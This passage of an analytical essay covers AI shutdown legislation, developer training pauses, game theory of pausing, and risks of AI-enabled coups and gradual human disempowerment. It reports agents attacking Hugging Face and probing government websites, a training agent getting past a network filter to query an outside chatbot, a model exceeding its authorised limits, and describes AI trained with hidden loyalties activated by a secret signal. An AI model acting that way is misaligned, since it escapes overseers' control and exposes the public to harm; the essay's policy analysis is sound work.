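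The sponsors reply that a statute would give the government a clear process as well as a power. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary would have to identify an incident and explain the order to Congress, and a court could review it. These safeguards improve on the June letter, but they are weaker than they look because the secretary who issued the order would also hear the first appeal, and the definition of an incident is broad. Still, rejecting the bill would not protect companies from misuse, since the government has already found another law it can use to order a stop.

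Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature and would rather have mandatory monitoring. He says AI systems don't yet seize computers in a way that prevents people from shutting them down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In July, OpenAI could stop its agents once it decided to, which supports his claim about shutdown. But monitoring only helps if somebody acts on its warnings, and lawmakers can require both monitoring and a response.

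### Would the president want a stop?

Under either House bill, the order would come from a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, so the president's view matters a great deal. Trump has spoken on both sides. In April 2026 he said in a television interview that there "should be" a kill switch for AI, without explaining who would control it. On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged slower development, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies.

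Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and the Associated Press notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Auditors can warn a company that a model is dangerous, but because the accord is voluntary, it gives nobody the power to make the company stop.

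Trump's words are a poor guide to what his government would do. It stopped Fable 5 three days after release, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Officials may have acted because they saw a threat from foreigners, which they are used to responding to. They might be more skeptical of a warning that an American model was escaping American control, especially if stopping it helped Chinese competitors.

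Congress would struggle to impose a shutdown law on an unwilling president. Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Several Republicans support some form of kill switch, but voting to override a president of their own party is harder than supporting a bill.

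### When companies stopped themselves

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake, according to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). In the following weeks, both Anthropic and OpenAI used brakes of their own.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. The paused work was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside firms and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

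OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

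These stops went further than Anthropic's own policy suggested. In February 2026, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet in August it paused some work even though competitors were close behind.

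The August pauses were short, though, and covered internal work while the companies' products stayed on sale. Each followed an incident that had embarrassed the company or was likely to, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether either company would accept a long stop that made it lose its position in the market.

### Why pausing alone is hard

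A simple game shows why a company might refuse a longer pause even if it would like everyone to stop. Two companies each choose to pause or run. The table gives one company's payoff, and the other company faces the same choice.

| This company | The other pauses | The other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Runs | 4 | 1 |

A company that runs earns 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other runs. So both companies run and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Anthropic's revised policy makes sense in this game, because a company that won't pause without a large lead is refusing to risk getting 0.

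A large enough penalty for running makes pausing the better choice. If a company that runs is certain to be penalized 1.5, running earns it 2.5 against a company that pauses and −0.5 against one that runs. Pausing earns more in both cases, as it does with any certain penalty above 1. If companies expect to be penalized only one time in ten, the penalty has to be above 10 to have the same effect on a company that chooses by its average payoff.

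The companies might also manage without a penalty if they meet in the same situation again and again. Suppose each pauses as long as the other does, and runs forever once the other has run. Let d be the value a company puts on next month's payoff relative to this month's. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − d), while running now is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Pausing is better when

3 > 4(1 − d) + d, which means d > 1/3.

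A company that cares at least half as much about next month as about this one would keep its side of the bargain. The bargain also requires each company to be able to check that the other has paused, and independent evaluators with permanent access could help with this. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. But the bargain fails if a company could gain a permanent lead by running for one month, because the other company could not punish it in later months.

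The game leaves out the danger of running, which a company partly bears itself. If a company expects a loss of 2 from an accident whenever it runs, pausing becomes the better choice even without a law. That may be roughly what happened in August, when both companies had just seen what their agents could do. A pause made for this reason might end early, because the fear of an accident fades faster than the wish to be ahead.

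### Is $20 million a day enough?

Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $190 million a day. The bill's maximum fine of $20 million a day is a little over 10% of that. If obeying an order would cost the company a fifth of its revenue, defying it and paying the fine would be cheaper.

In some ways, the comparison makes the penalty look weaker than it is. The revenue figure is uncertain, and an August report put it at just over $40 billion, which would make the fine about 18%. Stopping a model also saves the cost of running it. If that cost were 60% of revenue, a company that lost $190 million in sales would be only $76 million worse off, and the fine would be about a quarter of its loss. Customers might also switch to the company's older models instead of leaving.

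Besides the fine, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who defied the court could go to prison for contempt. So a large American company would probably obey. But the fine alone would not make it do so, and the model might keep running during a court case. A fine that grew with revenue would be harder to treat as a business expense. For a company with revenue of $70 billion in the previous year, the EU's 3% fine would be $2.1 billion, equal to 105 days of fines at the American maximum.

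### The price of stopping something people use

Customers can make a stop hard to carry out even when nobody disputes the right to order one. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because their work depended on GPT-4o and others because they had become attached to its manner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, and Altman wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day by then.

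OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o for commercial reasons, and it would presumably have resisted the protests for longer if the model had been dangerous. Still, the protests made OpenAI reverse its decision within days, even though GPT-4o had close substitutes. An agent that runs a company's payroll or a hospital's bookings would be much harder to give up.

The more people rely on a model, the more it costs to stop it. Suppose an alarm suggests that a model will do $10 billion of damage unless somebody stops it for a day. Roughly, stopping it is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is right, multiplied by $10 billion, is more than the cost of the stop.

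- If the stop costs $190 million in lost sales, it is worthwhile above a probability of 1.9%.
- If customers also lose enough to bring the total to $2 billion, it is worthwhile only above 20%.

A company deciding for itself may have a much higher threshold for stopping than the first figure. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its share is $1 billion, and it will stop only above 19%. Making companies liable for all the damage would bring this back to 1.9%. Liability would work less well for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

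Customers can make a stop less expensive by keeping an alternative ready. If an older model could take over most of the work, cutting the cost of a stop from $2 billion to $500 million, a stop would be worthwhile at 5% instead of 20%. The alternative has to not have the fault that caused the alarm, so an earlier model from the same developer may not be enough. Somebody also has to keep paying for it and practise using it in the years when nothing goes wrong.

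## What if only a few people hold the levers, or most people lose theirs?

A minister who orders a shutdown, a chief executive who pauses training and a cloud manager who closes an account are all exercising human control over an AI, and each decision takes only a few people. If one person could direct and stop every powerful AI system in the world, humans would still be in control in this sense, but almost everyone would be powerless. Control is relative to who has it, as Chin and colleagues argue, so anyone who wants humans to keep control of AI also has to ask which humans would have it.

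A small group could use AI to seize power, leaving most people without a say. Most people could also lose their say without any seizure, if institutions no longer needed them and so gradually stopped serving them.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume asked why the many let the few govern them so easily. He thought force couldn't explain it, because "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that rulers depend on opinion, by which he meant people's beliefs that a government is useful to them and has a right to rule, and their beliefs about who has a right to property. He thought this was true even of the harshest tyrannies, because a Roman emperor who could drive unarmed subjects like animals still had to persuade his guards.

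Hume treated fear and rewards as secondary sources of a ruler's power, because a ruler needs some authority before he can use either. One man's bodily strength, he wrote, does not reach far. Every ruler so far has therefore needed other people to obey him, but someone with an army of machines that obeyed only him would not.

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) offers a theory of whom a ruler has to satisfy. The *selectorate* is everyone with a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps him in office. Everyone in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a vote, but his tiny winning coalition consisted of the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

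Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If he spends it on clean water, every citizen gets a benefit worth $500. If he divides it among W essential supporters, each gets $1 billion ÷ W. His supporters prefer the handout when

1,000,000,000 ÷ W > 500, which means W < 2,000,000.

A ruler who needs 100 supporters can give them $10 million each, and if he builds waterworks instead, a rival will outbid him. If he needs 10 million voters, the same money comes to only $100 each, so he does better to build the waterworks. In this theory, the size of the winning coalition matters more than the ruler's kindness.

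Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, criticise the statistical evidence for a later version of the theory because the method left out variables, which could have biased the results. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* doubts that the theory's main concepts fit autocracies with no working institutions to govern succession. These are good reasons not to trust precise estimates of coalition size, but the worry about AI depends only on the broader claim that rulers take more care of the people they depend on.

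AI could reduce the number of people a ruler has to keep loyal by doing the work of soldiers, police officers and tax officials. Some of them would presumably object, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect members of a ruler's coalition to prefer institutions that make it less risky for them to desert the ruler. But a ruler could automate one unit at a time, and a commander might welcome machines that made his own unit stronger.

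### Coups that need few people

In an ordinary coup, the plotters need soldiers to follow them and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of these people may refuse or warn someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways that AI more capable than people could remove this obstacle.

The most direct way for a few people to take control is through an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Suppose a president replaces police officers with AI systems that follow all his orders, even unlawful ones. He can then have the supreme court's judges arrested without needing any human officer to agree. He may not need to hide his preparations, because he can defend each replacement as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign army.

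A hidden loyalty would suit someone who holds no public office, such as the head of an AI company. He could train AI systems to behave perfectly until they receive a secret signal, and sell them to the army. If the signal is one of a billion equally likely phrases and testers try a million, they have a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A company that uses its AI to build its next model might also pass the loyalty on to that model without most of its staff knowing.

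The remaining way is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A few people inside a company or government might have the only AI that is far better than any human at cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy. They could spend months gaining money and allies before anyone else had a comparable system.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to enforce rules against such uses, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties who can check one another. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a country bought its police robots from three companies and one fleet had a hidden loyalty, the other two fleets could oppose it.

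A partly automated army might already be dangerous, because coups have seldom needed a whole army. A few units that take the right buildings can succeed if the others wait to see who wins. This weakens the objection that a ruler would have to automate most of the army before he could ignore the people in it.

Rivals with similar AI are a stronger protection. If several companies have models of about equal strength, exclusive access may last only weeks, and a plotter might not achieve much in that time. But sharing a dangerous capability also lets more people misuse it. Limiting Mythos 5 to selected partners was a sensible precaution, though any such restriction gives those with access an advantage over everyone else.

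Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. Someone who has replaced soldiers with AI would have nobody to turn to if the systems had other aims, and a coup by a few people could then become a takeover by a rogue AI. This risk would make a careful plotter hesitate, though it might not stop a reckless one. Progress in making AI obedient would remove the risk for both. If Belrose and Pope are right that AI is easy to control, would-be dictators have less reason to fear using it, which makes them a greater threat to everyone else.

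### Can a model refuse its own developer?

An AI might refuse to help a small group take control, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those seeking power use a fair process, remain accountable to courts and elections, and act openly.

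Such a rule could stop a general, a minister or a dishonest employee who can only send requests to the model. It constrains Anthropic much less, because the company wrote the rule, can change it, and holds the weights. The constitution covers Claude models for general access, and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic would need engineers to retrain a model to drop the rule, and they could refuse or talk to the press, but they will have less power to prevent the retraining as AI does more of their work.

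One company's refusal also does little if the customer can go elsewhere. After Anthropic's dispute with the military over domestic surveillance, for instance, a competitor with a looser policy could have taken the work. Rules of this kind would protect people better if every leading developer adopted them and outsiders could check the training.

Even a sincere rule can go wrong in a disputed election, where each side may call the other illegitimate and a model that believes the wrong side will refuse lawful orders. The danger is smaller if the model only declines to help and still accepts being switched off. It is then like an official who refuses to sign an order but doesn't lock the minister out of the building, so the government can still find someone else to sign.

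### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to gain power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent. As AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative in almost every role, institutions will need people less, and competition will push them to use people less.

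The process is easiest to see in the economy. Suppose a furniture company replaces most of its workers with AI and cuts its prices. Its competitors then have to do the same or close, even if their managers would rather not. The workers who are replaced lose their wages and their power to strike. They also have less to spend, so other companies have less reason to make what they want and more reason to supply the owners of AI and other businesses.

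Culture could change in a similar way. Humans now produce most of the books, songs and political arguments people come across, and they have some sense of what is good for their audience. If AI systems produce most of these, and also provide much of people's company, whatever attracts attention or money will spread faster than people can learn whether it harms them. An opinion that suits AI companies, such as the view that wanting a human doctor in charge of a hospital is backward, might become common without anyone planning it.

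The state would then have less reason to listen to its citizens. Suppose it raises 100 a year, with 70 from taxes on people's work and purchases and 30 from taxes on companies. AI then does half of the work, so people pay only 35, while AI companies' profits triple company taxes to 90. The state now raises 125, but people provide 28% of its revenue instead of 70%. A finance minister choosing between jobs and data centres would have more reason to favour data centres. If AI also does the work of soldiers and officials, the state can keep order without the cooperation of many citizens.

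Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies with more money can pay for more lobbying and shape more of what people see, and a friendlier government can remove limits on automation. They think the loss could become effectively irreversible. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argues that this could happen even if every AI faithfully did what its operator wanted. According to Wiblin, he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure is his personal judgement and isn't derived from the step-by-step argument.

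#### The oil comparison

Some states already rely largely on revenue that few of their citizens help to produce. A government that sells oil can pay its army and officials without taxing the public much, so it has less reason to bargain with the public. Political scientists call such a country a *rentier state*. Several Gulf monarchies have given their citizens subsidised housing and public jobs, but little say in who governs.

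Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its people and saves much of the oil money in a public fund. So this kind of revenue doesn't destroy democracy by itself, and countries with strong institutions may fare better. But comparing AI to oil may understate the risk, because every oil state still needs people as soldiers, teachers and engineers.

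Hume thought a government could last for ages with power and property in different hands, because people are attached to the government they are used to. Voters might therefore keep their political power long after losing their economic power. But he also warned that a group with a lot of property and even a small constitutional share of power can gradually stretch its authority, as the House of Commons had done in England. The owners of AI companies, who can vote and lobby like anyone else, would be well placed to do this.

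### What exactly would people lose?

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what human disempowerment means and what has to happen for powerful AI to bring it about. In Chin and colleagues' summary, he separates three mechanisms:

- *domination*, where AI systems actively exercise power over people
- *incapacitation*, where AI systems weaken people's power to get desirable things
- *disenfranchisement*, where AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

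A town could suffer domination, incapacitation or disenfranchisement without the other two. If an AI system decides who may leave their house, it dominates the residents. If AI companies outbid the residents for land and electricity, the companies incapacitate them without giving any orders. If the residents live in comfort but have no say in how an AI plans the town, they are disenfranchised. Bales writes about AI systems, but a small group of people using AI could also do all three.

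The main economic objection to gradual disempowerment is that some people will still earn a large income from capital even when nobody earns wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection and calls the economic argument for disempowerment unconvincing as stated, though it says the wider threat may be plausible. The objection is sound against the claim that *all* humans would become poor. But the paper also says that only a small fraction of people would own the capital, which leaves most people with nothing to bargain with unless the state shares the income.

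Governments could tax AI and give everyone shares in an index fund, which owns a slice of every company on the stock market. Defenders of the original argument reply that such a fund may miss much of the growth. Suppose listed companies make up half of the economy and grow by 5% a year, while new private AI companies make up the other half and grow by 20%. After 20 years, the fund's companies are worth 2.65 times as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 6.5%. The fund's owners are richer but have far less relative power. They have avoided incapacitation, at least if land and energy prices haven't risen faster than their income. They could still be disenfranchised, and many shareholders today already have little idea what the companies they own are doing.

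Another criticism is that the process would end with a few powerful people or misaligned AI in charge, rather than with all humans gradually losing power together. The difference might be small for most people, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the outcome, because governments can regulate or tax a few identifiable owners but have no such target in a process that nobody directs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Societies might interrupt it if they disliked the results. But developers' pauses in August lasted only weeks, and a country that slowed automation while others went ahead would expect to lose business.

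Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power might even be good. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. The example shows that losing relative power need not be a tragedy, but the aristocrats' descendants could still work, vote and own property in a society that needed people like them. Whether most people would do as well after losing power to AI depends on who or what controlled the AI, and on whether that person or system had any lasting reason to treat them decently.

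### Central control or many centres?

A few large companies are easier to stop than many small ones. Suppose each company running copies of a rogue AI has a 95% chance of obeying an order to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 77% with five companies and 8% with 50. This is the attraction of MIRI's proposal to gather AI chips in a few known places.

The same concentration makes it easier to seize power. Suppose the head of each leading company has a 1% chance of attempting it. If there is only one such company, the chance of an attempt is 1%, but nobody may be able to resist it. With 50 companies, the chance of at least one attempt rises to about 40%, but the plotter faces 49 others with similar systems. Having many centres of power would probably lead to more attempts, but fewer would succeed.

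Narayanan and Kapoor prefer control of AI to be spread among many groups. They argue that keeping AI in a few hands would require increasingly intrusive enforcement as models become cheaper to build, and would make society depend on a few models, so that one flaw could cause failures everywhere at once. They favour *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to prevent attacks, limit the damage and recover. Their proposals include stronger cybersecurity, protection for whistleblowers, and open models that defenders can study and use.

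The choice between resilience and central control depends largely on how much harm a single uncontrolled system could do before others stopped it. If hospitals and banks can repair the damage, resilience is the better policy, because it avoids creating a central power worth seizing. If one system could cause a pandemic, a thousand well-behaved systems might not help in time, and the case for central control is much stronger. Nobody knows which case will apply to AI in ten years, and a government that builds central control as a precaution can't be sure that its successors will give it up.

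Some central rules spread power instead of concentrating it. A pause that binds all the leading companies equally does this by giving others time to catch up, but if it binds only half of them, it helps the other half get further ahead.

#### More than one key

A government could also keep a powerful lever but divide the authority to use it among several keyholders. Suppose each keyholder decides independently and agrees to 90% of justified orders and 10% of abusive ones.

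| Rule | Justified orders carried out | Abusive orders carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder decides | 90% | 10% |
| Two keyholders must both agree | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two keyholders is enough | 99% | 19% |
| Two of three keyholders must agree | 97% | 3% |

Requiring both keyholders to agree nearly eliminates abuse, but it also blocks almost one in five justified orders. Requiring two of three to agree allows less abuse than a single keyholder would and blocks fewer justified orders. Governments can also vary the rule by decision. They might let any one keyholder stop a rogue AI, since a mistaken stop is usually reversible, but require every keyholder's consent to change whom a police or military system obeys. A president who can stop systems alone could still abuse that power by switching off the ones that opponents or the courts rely on.

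Most of the benefit disappears if the keyholders are not independent. If one person can appoint and dismiss all three, they may agree to whatever he orders, and the risk of abuse is again at least as high as with a single keyholder. For example, two officers have to act together to launch an American nuclear missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch.

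Formal independence may not be enough either. Nvidia's board is separate from the government, and on 17 November 2026 it said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal. Lau and colleagues report that it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressured its directors. The board may also have been worried about investors, since the company had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left. Still, a board that reverses its decision about its chief executive within a week might not resist pressure for long over a military AI contract.

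Courts are harder to pressure, especially where judges can't be dismissed, and they have to give public reasons. But they are slow and depend on other people to enforce their rulings. A president who ignores a court risks disobedience from human officials and police, but not from an AI workforce loyal only to him. A court would therefore have to intervene while he was still acquiring that workforce.

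Outside auditors could help at that stage by checking whose orders a system follows before a government buys it. To look for a hidden loyalty, they would need to see the training data and the weights as well as the model's answers. Like evaluators inside companies, they would also need to be free to report their findings to someone with the power to act. A legislature could appoint the auditor, and the opposition and the courts could receive the report at the same time as the government. This would protect only countries where the opposition still had some power.

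### The votes of November 2026

The American midterm elections are evidence that the public still has some leverage. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

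The ballot measures are stronger evidence of leverage than the poll because a ballot measure changes a rule. Voters in an exit poll may name an issue because the pollster asks about it, and those who want more data centres can also call them a major factor. AI companies need land, electricity, water and permits in particular places, so the people who live there can refuse them things they need. Hume described a similar dependence on opinion, but he was writing about rulers rather than companies that depend on local opinion.

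But much of the opposition to data centres may have little to do with who controls AI. People also object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. A company could satisfy these voters by paying for its own power station, and would then depend on them less. A company refused in one town can also build in another, or abroad, and the measures may not affect data centres already running.

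Some politicians want to go further and use the votes to pause AI development. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, has called for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, though some were also lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

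The elections contradict the idea that ordinary people have already lost control. Politicians thought voters cared about AI and that ignoring them was risky. But the elections are weak evidence of how long this will last, because the voters of 2026 still had jobs, paid most of the taxes, and lived where companies wanted to build. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, voters have a better chance now of securing a share of AI's profits, or a public say in whose orders AI follows, than they will have once companies and governments no longer need them.
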